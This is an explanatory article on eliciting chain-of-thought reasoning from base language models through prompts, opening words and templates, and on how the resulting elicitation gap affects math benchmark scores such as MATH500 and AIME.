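# Eliciting chain-of-thought reasoning from base language models without fine-tuning, and what the elicitation gap does to capability measurements

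## Base models, chain of thought and the elicitation gap

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. Developers first train the network on a very large collection of web pages, books, papers and code, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. This stage is called pretraining, and a model that has had no other training is a base model. The chatbots most people have used began as base models and were then trained further to follow instructions.

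Base models are hard to test because many of them solve a mathematics problem far more often after a slight change to the prompt or the first words of the response, even with the same weights. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a plain test and its score with the best method known for getting it to answer correctly. In mathematics, the better method usually gets the model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it states an answer.

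### How a base model writes

The model writes one token at a time. Given a question q, the network computes probabilities for the first token of the response. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response o, made of tokens o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on, is therefore a product:

p(o | q) = p(o₁ | q) × p(o₂ | q, o₁) × p(o₃ | q, o₁, o₂) × …

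Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, so an unusual first token can change everything after it. The network also processes the question and response as one continuous sequence, with no boundary between them.

The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. The alternative is to draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling their spread. The program divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Compared with the model's own probabilities, a temperature of 0.6 favours likely tokens more strongly, while a temperature above 1 gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. As the temperature approaches zero, the result approaches greedy decoding.

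The network is a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state or activation, from the output of the layer below at that position and all earlier ones. The network then computes the probabilities for the next token from the top layer's hidden state at the last position.

This procedure doesn't require the model to answer questions. On the web, a question is often followed by another question, as on a worksheet or a list of frequently asked questions, and a base model may continue a prompt in the same way. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking the early model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. It might go on to the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting the pattern of a random web page.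 According to Fortune (2022), the same request might well produce a series of similar phrases.

A base model's response may look like an answer without being one. Textbooks print wrong answers to explain the mistake, and Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, point out that a base model can do the same, giving option C and then explaining why C is incorrect. They also gave 13 base models thousands of short logic prompts in two forms. In one, the premises were "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Ann had lunch", from which it follows that Sam made dinner. In the other, the second premise was "Sam made dinner", from which nothing follows about Ann. Most of the models completed both forms with the same verbal pattern, which gave a correct conclusion in the first and a fallacy in the second. This is good evidence that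 pattern completion can produce a correct conclusion on a one-line template, but much weaker evidence about solutions that run to several hundred tokens.

"Base model" is also a looser term than the definition suggests. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding instructions and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, which is odd for models trained only to continue text. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on open base models, attributes the Qwen2.5 models' ability to follow instructions to the large amount of synthetic text in their pretraining data. Some of what a prompt brings out of such a model may be there because its developers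 included worked solutions in that data.

### One word problem, three continuations

Two-thirds of the students at a school take music, and 834 students take music. How many students does the school have? Half of 834 is 417, which is one third of the school, and three times 417 is 1,251.

A base model might continue this with a second question, about the students who take art, and never return to the first. That example is hypothetical, but in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied "Chicken" as the first word of the response to a factorization problem, and the model made up a problem about chicken nuggets.

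The other two continuations are real responses to the music problem from Olmo-3-7B, an open base model with seven billion weights. When Wang and colleagues began the response with "Answer", the model gave the wrong answer, 1,002, in a response of only five tokens. When they began it with "Okay", the same model restated the problem, worked out what two-thirds of the total meant and reached 1,251 after 335 tokens. The standard prompt for this model asks for a step-by-step solution, but beginning the response with "Answer" evidently overrode that instruction.

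One explanation for why written steps help is that they let the model feed later layers' results back into earlier ones. Within a single run of the network, information moves up through the layers and across to later positions but never back down, so a late result can re-enter the bottom layer only as a written token. Once the model has written "one third is 417", the next run takes 417 as input and only the tripling remains.

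Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this bottleneck for Google's Gemma 3 models in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They calculate an upper limit on the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that can occur between one written token and the next. At full input length, the limit is 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. A model can do many more operations in parallel within that limit, but it has to write out intermediate results for any calculation that needs a longer chain of dependent steps.

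Theorems support this point. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer (the architecture of nearly all these models) that answers at once cannot simulate every finite-state machine, a very simple step-by-step device. It can if it first generates a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the input length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T intermediate steps let a transformer of fixed depth solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve.

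These results concern what a model could compute, under some setting of its weights, as inputs grow. They do not show that a seven-billion-weight model cannot halve 834 and triple the result in one run, and it may well be able to. A second possible explanation is that the opening word determines which kind of document the model continues, and that some kinds contain more correct arithmetic than others. Wang and colleagues found that "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in a late portion of Olmo's training data, while the hidden states of a response that opens with "Answer" resemble those of short question-and-answer documents. The two explanations are compatible, and telling them apart requires experiments that vary the length of the text separately from its content.

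### What one can change

A researcher who wants better answers from a base model can intervene in four places.

- **The prompt.** This covers the wording of the question, the template around it, any solved examples placed before it, and opening words supplied for the response. The first chain-of-thought experiments changed only this.
- **The sampling.** The program can follow a less likely token, adjust the temperature, or draw many responses and choose among them.
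- **The activations.** During generation one can add a vector to the hidden states, pushing them in a direction that goes with step-by-step writing.
- **The weights.** Further training changes the model itself.

Elicitation without fine-tuning leaves the model's pretrained weights unchanged. Some methods still involve training, because they fit a small vector or a classifier that runs beside the model, but they qualify because removing the addition restores the original model exactly. This definition of elicitation is narrower than common usage. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, counts access to a command line or the internet as elicitation, and many safety evaluators include fine-tuning.

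Two kinds of training that change a model's weights are useful comparisons for prompting. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on chosen pairs of questions and responses, usually computing the loss only on the response tokens. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own attempts. In the version common for mathematics, the model writes a group of responses to each question, and a program checks the final answers against the key. Training then makes the tokens of better-than-average responses more probable and those of the others less probable. When researchers apply RL to a base model without supervised fine-tuning first, the result is a natural comparison for a good prompt, because both start from the same weights.

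The suspicion that such training mostly brings out abilities a model already has dates back to at least 2022. That year, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* said that instruction training "unlocks" abilities in GPT-3 that were hard to elicit through prompting alone. It argued that the training had limited room to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

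### Benchmarks and pass@k

Three sets of math problems recur in this literature. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, with 1,319 in its test set. MATH500 (also written MATH-500) is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger set of competition problems. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a hard contest for high-school students with only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points. Strong reasoning models now score near the maximum on the older sets, but a small base model's scores on all three still vary with how it is prompted.

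The usual score is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled response is correct. Its generalisation, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. To estimate it, one draws n responses to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number c that are correct. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the reported figure is the average over all problems. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked from the n are all wrong. With four responses, one of them correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The tempting shortcut of treating 0.25 as the true success rate gives 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44, and on average the shortcut comes out too low. Sampling settings enter as well. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, notes that a higher temperature can hurt pass@1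 and help pass@100, since variety is worth more when only one success has to turn up.

### Defining the gap

Let S(M, B, e) be the score of model M on benchmark B when the tester uses elicitation method e, and let e₀ be the default test. The elicitation gap is

gap(M, B) = max S(M, B, e) − S(M, B, e₀)

with the maximum taken over the methods that somebody has tried. Wang and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 42.2% for Olmo-3-7B on MATH500 under their main prompt. Supplying two opening tokens, a full stop with a paragraph break and then "Okay", raised it to 77.9%. The gap is 35.7 points.

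The size of the gap depends on which two prompts are compared. The same researchers also ran an automatic prompt optimizer, which produced an opening about analysing the problem carefully that scored 67.0%. Using that as the best score would have given a gap of 24.8 points. Keeping their chosen opening but taking as the default another common prompt, which asks for the answer in a box and scored 35.2%, would have given a gap of 42.7 points. Picking the best of many prompts by their scores on the test problems also selects partly for luck. Wang and colleagues avoided this by choosing their opening on separate training problems, without looking at the answer key.

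Apart from such luck, a measured gap is a lower bound on the true one, because someone may later find a better method. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, reports that researchers have found hidden abilities in models long after release. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) concludes that a capability claim which omits the method of elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". This matters to safety testers because weak elicitation can make a model look less capable than it would be when used by skilled or malicious people, as AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns.

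### Why a score comes out low

A model may score badly because it lacks the ability, because nothing in the test triggered the ability, or because the grader failed to recognise a correct answer. The score alone does not show which of these is the cause.

Repeated sampling helps with the first two. Under the default prompt, Olmo-3-7B solved 42.2% of MATH500 problems with one sample (pass@1) and 94.0% with sixteen (pass@16). The "Okay" opening raised pass@16 only to 95.4%, so it mainly changed how often correct responses appeared. Pass@k overstates a model's ability when answers are easy to guess, because sixteen guesses at a small whole number will sometimes include the right one.

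Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder. On the 2024 AIME, the same model's pass@16 was 51.9% without the opening and 56.6% with it. The unsolved problems may be beyond the model, or may need a method nobody has tried. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for another base model, Llama-3.1-8B, among those they tested, and that result has the same two possible explanations. Because of this uncertainty, Chan and colleagues argue that research on reasoning errors should favour instruction-trained models, where a wrong answer is more likely to be a failed attempt at a right one. They accept that steering a base model at inference time can control for the problem, but object to studies that never check for it.

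Failures of recognition occur when the grader misses a correct answer. The grader Wang and colleagues used looks for a line that starts with "Answer:" or, failing that, an answer in a box or after a phrase such as "Final answer". It marks a response wrong if it can't extract an answer. Base models also often keep writing after they have answered. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes models that finish one problem and go straight on to write another, so a grader that takes the last number in the text may pick up the answer to the wrong question. To prevent this, *BOSE* ends generation as soon as the model writes "Problem:". On the music question, that rule could change the mark from wrong to right for a response that had already reached 1,251. A gap that includes such cases overstates how much reasoning the better method brought out.

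## Worked examples and "Let's think step by step"

The first people to get a large base model to write out its reasoning steps were mostly hobbyists. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, early users of OpenAI's GPT-3 and players of AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure that ran on it, did this in July 2020. They found that GPT-3 failed at simple multiplication but could solve the same problems if the prompt set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through them.

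In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, Robertson (2020) used a dialogue of this kind to add a list of numbers. One copy of GPT-3 returned the first number on the list while another kept the running total. The method was slow, and the model made mistakes on larger sums. One reader commented that it can be hard to tell how much of the work in such demonstrations the human is doing through the prompt. This concern applies to every method in this section, because a prompt can supply part of a solution as well as bring out an ability.

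Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that prompts mostly bring out abilities a model already has. OpenAI had presented GPT-3 as a model that learns a task from a few solved examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting). Reynolds and McDonell thought the examples only showed the model which of its existing abilities to use. They tested French-to-English translation, which takes far more than ten sentence pairs to learn, and scored the output by its overlap with human translations. With OpenAI's prompt format, a mid-sized GPT-3 scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. With a format that gave just the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, it scored 33.3 with no examples and 33.4 with ten.

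They also gave GPT-3 the opening "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but published only sample outputs, with no scores. In one, GPT-3 had to find f(f(3)) for f(x) = x·x. It correctly wrote that f(3) is 9, but then answered 27 instead of 81.

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of having models write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". Most of its experiments involved fine-tuning, but it also tested a pretrained model with 137 billion weights using examples alone. The task was to evaluate polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, and the scratchpad listed the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) before the total. Four examples with scratchpads raised accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1%.

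On a second task, predicting the output of short Python programs, the scratchpad raised the few-shot score from 11% to 26.5%, but only after a change to the grading. The original grader looked for the final value under the variable name "output", but the model kept using the name from inside the program, so it scored roughly zero.

### Eight worked examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did the same in ordinary English. An ordinary few-shot prompt pairs each question with its answer. Theirs put a short worked solution between the two. Here is a one-example prompt in that style, with the music problem as the question to be solved:

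> Question: A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 10 rolls. How many rolls are left? Answer: Four trays of 6 rolls hold 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. The baker sold 10, so 24 − 10 = 14 are left. The answer is 14. Question: Two-thirds of the students at a school take music, and 834 students take music. How many students does the school have? Answer:

The most likely continuation is now another short solution that ends in "The answer is" and a number. That ending also makes the answer easy for a grader to find.

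Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used them on several sets of word problems, with greedy decoding. The largest model they tested was Google's PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, it scored 17.9% with plain examples and 56.9% with worked ones. The previous best was 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model checking its solutions.

The gain from worked examples depended heavily on model size. They raised the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 9.6% to 29.9%, but the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. Some of the difference was in how well the models understood the question. When asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, the 62-billion-parameter model multiplied 4 by 6, while the largest model converted the length to 48 inches and divided.

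Gwern suggests a simple explanation for why size matters. If a solution has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, the whole solution is right with probability pⁿ. For five steps, that is 95% at p = 0.99, 59% at p = 0.9, and 8% at p = 0.6. This explains why small models gained little, but not why some did worse than with plain examples. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never reached a readable answer, so part of that loss may be a grading failure.

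"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" concluded that the method only helps at around 100 billion parameters. That looks too strong even for the paper's own data, where the method also helped the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The conclusion also hasn't held since, because the "Okay" opening helped the much smaller Olmo-3-7B.

They also ran a control that helps to show whether written steps work because each result feeds into the next or because the model imitates a better kind of text. They moved the worked solution to after the answer. LaMDA, another Google model, had scored 6.5% on GSM8K with plain examples and 14.3% with worked ones. With the solution after the answer, it scored 6.1%. The prompt still contained the same worked arithmetic, so the improvement depended on the steps coming before the answer. This favours the first explanation, although a text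 that gives the answer before the solution is also a slightly different kind of text.

### One phrase and no examples

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples altogether. Their procedure runs the model twice:

1. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step." The model continues from there. On the music problem it might work out that one third of the school is 417 students and that the school has 1,251.
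2. The second prompt contains the question, the phrase and everything the model has just written, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The program takes the first number in the continuation as the answer.

The second run is needed because the prompt has no examples to show the model how to end its response. The comparison prompt put a similar request for the answer straight after the question.

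The best-known results are a jump from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of fairly easy multi-step word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Both come from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. (The "GPT-3" results in Wei and colleagues' paper are from the same model.) Kojima and colleagues put the base-model results in an appendix, and for GPT-3 they are much lower. These are the MultiArith scores, in percent:

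| Model | Training | Question only | With the phrase | Eight plain examples | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175B | base | 3.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | instruction-tuned | 8.0 | 47.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | instruction-tuned | 17.7 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 93.0 |

When prompted with "Let's think step by step", the base model scored less than half as much as text-davinci-001, but with worked examples it scored higher than that model. The prompt therefore determined which model looked better. It makes sense that a request works better on a model trained to follow requests, while a base model does better with a pattern to continue.

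The phrase helped PaLM much more than it helped the original GPT-3. With the phrase, the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM rose from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K and from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith. The 8-billion-parameter version rose only from 2.1% to 2.4% on GSM8K. The phrase did not improve MultiArith scores for open base models such as GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and OPT (13 billion).

The wording mattered too, at least for text-davinci-002. On MultiArith, the word "First," scored 77.3%, almost as high as "Let's think step by step". "Let's think" scored 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly lower than using no phrase.

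Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that Wei and colleagues' paper appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. For most of that time, anyone going by published scores would have underestimated a model that was already in public use.

### What the examples contribute

If "Let's think step by step" can produce much of the gain from worked examples without showing a solution, the examples can't be teaching all of the arithmetic. Comparing scores gives a rough estimate of how much the examples add beyond the phrase. On GSM8K, eight worked examples raised PaLM's score by 44.4 points over the bare question, and the phrase alone raised it by 30.5, or about 69% as much. For the original GPT-3 on MultiArith, the share was only 38%.

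A more direct test is to damage the examples and see what happens. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, did this with the 62-billion-weight PaLM, changing one feature of the worked solutions at a time. On GSM8K the scores were:

| Solutions in the examples | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None, answers only | 10.1 |
| Correct | 27.4 |
| Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.7 |
| Wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4 |
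| Sentences without equations | 21.5 |
| People and objects that don't match the question | 16.6 |
| Equations without sentences | 10.0 |

Wrong arithmetic in the worked examples lowered the score by only three points, apparently because the model did its own arithmetic on the new question instead of copying the false sums. Pairing a question about Shawn's toys with a solution about Teddy's cookies lowered the score by almost eleven points, even though the solution's arithmetic was correct. So the solution's relevance to the question mattered more than its correctness.

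*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) reached a similar view using examples with invalid reasoning. It identifies two properties those examples still had. Their steps were relevant, meaning they used the numbers, people and things in the question, and coherent, meaning no step relied on a result that only appeared later. In the baker problem, subtracting 4 trays from 6 rolls would be nonsense, but it would be relevant and could be coherent. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) summarises the earlier work as showing that invalid examples have little effect.

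That can't be the full explanation, because wrong examples greatly reduced accuracy on another of Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's tasks. The model had to say whether a sentence about sport was plausible, such as one about the basketball player Jamal Murray being "perfect from the line". A correct worked solution names the player's sport, names the sport the action belongs to, and answers yes if they match. These examples raised the score from 71.1% without steps to 93.7%. With the wrong sports in the examples, the score was 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing.

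Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suspect the false facts confused the model about what the task was. I would explain it by what the model has to get from the prompt.

A model trained on many word problems has already learned how a sum leads to an answer, so a false sum in an example does little harm. In the sports task, the examples themselves show how two statements lead to a yes or a no, and false facts break that rule. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) also found that errors in an example's intermediate steps do more damage than errors in its final answer, which would be odd if the steps conveyed only a format.

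Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 worked commonsense questions and then tested it on algebra. Both sets were multiple choice, and the score rose from 22.4% to 31.9%, compared with 39.0% with algebra examples. Commonsense questions don't show how to do algebra, so this gain must have come from the format of the examples. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, the model scored only 27.0% with the same commonsense examples, compared with 88.2% with arithmetic ones.

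For school arithmetic, the evidence fits the view that examples mainly convey form and relevance. That view has less support for unfamiliar procedures. Wei and colleagues asked PaLM to join the last letters of the words in a name, and their examples spelled out the whole method. PaLM's score on two-word names rose from 7.6% to nearly 100%. With the same two-word examples, it scored 63.0% on four-word names, so it was doing more than copying, but the prompt had clearly supplied the procedure.

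### Where written steps help little or do harm

Worked solutions help most on problems that need several steps. On word problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with or without them, and adding them lowered the 62-billion-parameter model's score from 87.9% to 85.6%.

The effect on commonsense questions is less predictable. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, worked examples raised the largest PaLM's score from 78.1% to 79.9% but lowered text-davinci-002's from 79.5% to 73.5%. Kojima and colleagues' "Let's think step by step" also lowered text-davinci-002's score, from 68.8% to 64.6%. Some failures were about format, as when the model was asked what is necessary for getting in shape, listed exercise, diet and sleep, and then chose three options at once. In others, the steps led the model to a wrong answer when it had been right without them. It correctly chose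 "child's room" as the likely place for a toy car when it answered directly, but when it reasoned in steps, it added that a child's room is in a house and chose "house".

Extra steps can also spoil a finished solution. In one problem, adult meals cost $5, children eat free, and a group of 15 includes 8 children. The model correctly worked out $35 for the seven adults, then added the 8 children and answered 43.

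An apparent gain can also come entirely from a poor baseline prompt. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the phrase seemed to raise text-davinci-002's score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But random guessing would score 50%, so 12.7% suggests that the model wasn't giving usable answers. When the prompt for the final answer was just "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the phrase and 52.3% with it.

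Most of these limits date from 2022, and the comparison has changed since then. According to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI retrospective, models needed a prompt to reason step by step at the start of 2025, and most new ones now do so by default. For those models, the informative test is to prevent step-by-step reasoning. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a 2026 study by Woodruff and colleagues that did this with frontier models, and gives the result as a 50% success rate on problems three minutes long.

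Prompting can still matter a good deal for models that don't reason at length by default. *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 prompted reasoning operations that it could call while solving a problem. GPT-4.1's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 32% to 53%, or about six more problems out of 30. GPT-4.1 is instruction-tuned, though, so this result is only weak evidence about base models.

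### Few-shot prompting of newer base models

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight recent base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On GSM8K without examples, the base models did better, by 32.7 points in the case of Llama3-70B. With eight worked examples, the two groups scored similarly. The paper suggests that instruction tuning makes models more dependent on examples.

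That comparison isn't quite fair, because the score was pass@20 and the two groups of models sampled their twenty responses differently. The base models' method deliberately started each response with a different first token, while the instruction-tuned models used ordinary random sampling. Some of the base models' advantage may come from the greater variety in their responses.

The results for base models alone avoid this problem, and they are mixed:

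| Base model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, examples | MedCalc, no examples | MedCalc, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 83.3 | 42.7 | 52.1 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 93.3 | 61.9 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3B | 56.7 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 93.0 | 52.1 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 79.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 95.4 | 51.7 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 63.0 | 79.0 |
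| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 97.9 | 76.2 | 89.4 |

Munjal and colleagues conclude that base models benefit from examples too, but their results were mixed. On GSM8K, examples helped only four of the eight base models. All three Qwen3 models got worse, possibly because their pretraining data already contained many worked solutions, as *SimpleRL-Zoo* suggests of Qwen2.5. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, six of the eight improved, several by a wide margin, but the other two, the 3-billion-parameter models, lost more than 15 points each.

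Pass@20 is also a poor measure of a prompt's effect. Worked examples could make correct answers far more frequent on GSM8K while barely changing pass@20, as the "Okay" opening did with Olmo-3-7B.

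## One model, four prompt formats: Qwen2.5-Math from 0% to 69%

Like the Qwen3 models that did worse with worked examples, their predecessor Qwen2.5-Math scored higher without them. Alibaba released this family of base models in 2024 after training it heavily on mathematics. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues compared four prompt formats and found that it did best when given only the problem, with no examples or instructions. The worst format reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score to zero.

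### The four formats

A prompt template is fixed text that a program puts around every question. With the music problem from earlier, the model would receive the following:

| Format | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| R1 template | A paragraph describing a conversation in which an assistant first thinks and then answers, with tags around each part. Then the music problem, labelled as the user's, then the assistant's label and an opening tag for its thoughts. |
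| Qwen-Math template | A system message asking for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer. Then the music problem between markers for the user's turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. |
| Four examples | Four other problems with their solutions, then the music problem. |
| No template | The music problem. |

The R1 template comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to a base model. The Qwen-Math template uses the chat format of Alibaba's instruction-tuned models. Its markers are special tokens, which developers reserve to show where a speaker's turn begins and ends. Llama-3.1-8B has no pretrained tokens of this kind, so *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of how RL changes reasoning, used the R1 template for Llama and the Qwen-Math template for Qwen.

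Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding and cut responses off at 3,000 tokens, because Qwen2.5-Math can only handle about 4,000 tokens of prompt and response together. They tested on MATH500, the 2024 AIME, the easier AMC contest, and two harder collections called Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. These are the scores in percent:

| Format | 1.5B, MATH500 | 7B, MATH500 | 1.5B, average of five tests | 7B, average of five tests |
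|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Math template | 33.0 | 50.6 | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four examples | 50.4 | 61.6 | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| No template | 61.8 | 69.0 | 33.1 | 38.2 |

One of the scores behind these averages is misprinted. The published table gives the 7B model 0.2% on the 2024 AIME without a template, which is impossible with one response to each of 30 problems because each correct answer is worth 3.3 points. An average of 38.2 across the five benchmarks requires a total of about 191, and the other four scores add up to 170.8, which leaves about 20.2 for the AIME. The model almost certainly solved six of the 30 problems, or 20%, and the table gives this as the fraction 0.2.

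Liu and colleagues report that dropping the template improved results by about 60% over a prompt with four examples. That is the relative gain in the 7B model's average across five tests, which rose from 23.8% to 38.2%. The gain was only 7.4 percentage points on MATH500 but 23.3 on the AMC.

The 7B model's elicitation gap on MATH500 is therefore 7.4 points if the default test uses four examples, 18.4 if it uses the Qwen-Math template, and 69.0 if it uses the R1 template. RL papers that start from one of the templates count part of this gap as a gain from training. The format also affects which model scores higher. The 1.5B model beat the 7B model by 21.2 points on MATH500 with the R1 template but lost in the other three formats.

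### Whether the model answers at all

A model can score zero because it got every problem wrong or because it never tried to solve them. Liu and colleagues checked for the second possibility by having another model judge whether each response answered the question, as described earlier. The answering rate is the share of responses judged to be attempts, however bad.

The test covered six base models, each without a template and with each of the two templates. The three Qwen2.5 models did best without a template, answering every bare question. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and DeepSeek-V3-Base all answered more often with the R1 template. This makes sense for models that learned mostly from ordinary documents, because the template describes an assistant solving the user's problem, so a solution would naturally come next.

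For each model, Liu and colleagues then chose the format with the highest answering rate and sampled eight responses to each question. All six models produced enough correct answers to give RL a reward signal, and the Qwen2.5 models did best. A plain question understates what Llama and DeepSeek can do, and a template understates what Qwen2.5 can do, so a test that gives every model the same prompt will underestimate one group or the other.

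### Questions and answers in the pretraining data

Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-Math on text in which each question was followed directly by its answer. The effect of such text is easy to see from the training objective. For a document made of a question q and an answer o, pretraining increases

log p(q, o) = log p(q) + log p(o | q)

Supervised fine-tuning increases the second term. A model pretrained on many such documents has in effect already had some fine-tuning, with no template between the question and the answer. A bare question then looks like its training data, while a template adds text that rarely or never came before an answer in that data.

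Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supports part of this. Yang and colleagues describe using an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, to extract and refine question-answer pairs from mathematical documents and to write new ones. The first version of the collection had 700 billion tokens. For Qwen2.5-Math, a chat model specialised in mathematics wrote more material, and the collection grew to over a trillion tokens. The report doesn't describe how the pairs were joined in the training text, so the direct concatenation is still a guess.

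Liu and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had extra pretraining on mathematical web pages. After they trained it further on concatenated questions and answers, its MATH500 score fell from 18.4% to 0.6%. They appear to have tested it with the R1 template, which they later used for its RL training. If so, the result resembles the 7B Qwen model's zero and fits the hypothesis. But the hypothesis also predicts a high score without a template, and they didn't report that score, so one can't rule out that the extra training simply damaged the model.

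### Memorised test problems

The pretraining data may also have included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the truncated problems word for word and answered 53.6% of them correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

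In one example, the prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama made up a different question about divisors. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after both models had come out, neither could complete any problem when given the first 60% of its text.

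Memorisation could also explain why the model does well when given only the bare problem. A memorised page would show the problem without a chat template, so adding one might interfere with recall. Wu and colleagues also found that Alibaba's official chat template substantially lowered the MATH500 scores of both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with greedy decoding and when averaged over 16 random samples. Because so many of the problems are memorised, these scores can't show whether the template interferes with recall or with reasoning.

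Newer problems help to separate the two. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, tested the larger Qwen2.5-32B with no template and with two versions of the chat template. Both templates ask for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, one in the user's message after the question and the other in a system message before it. The scores, in percent, are averages over 8 or 32 runs:

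| Test | No template | Request after the question | Request before the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 70.1 | 46.8 | 41.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 34.9 | 32.3 |

The 2025 AIME and HMMT, another high-school contest, took place months after Alibaba released the model, so it can't have memorised their problems. On the 2025 AIME, the model still scored about three to five times as high with the bare problem as with the templates. The scores are low, since 8.3% is only two or three problems out of 30, but memorisation alone can't easily explain the difference.

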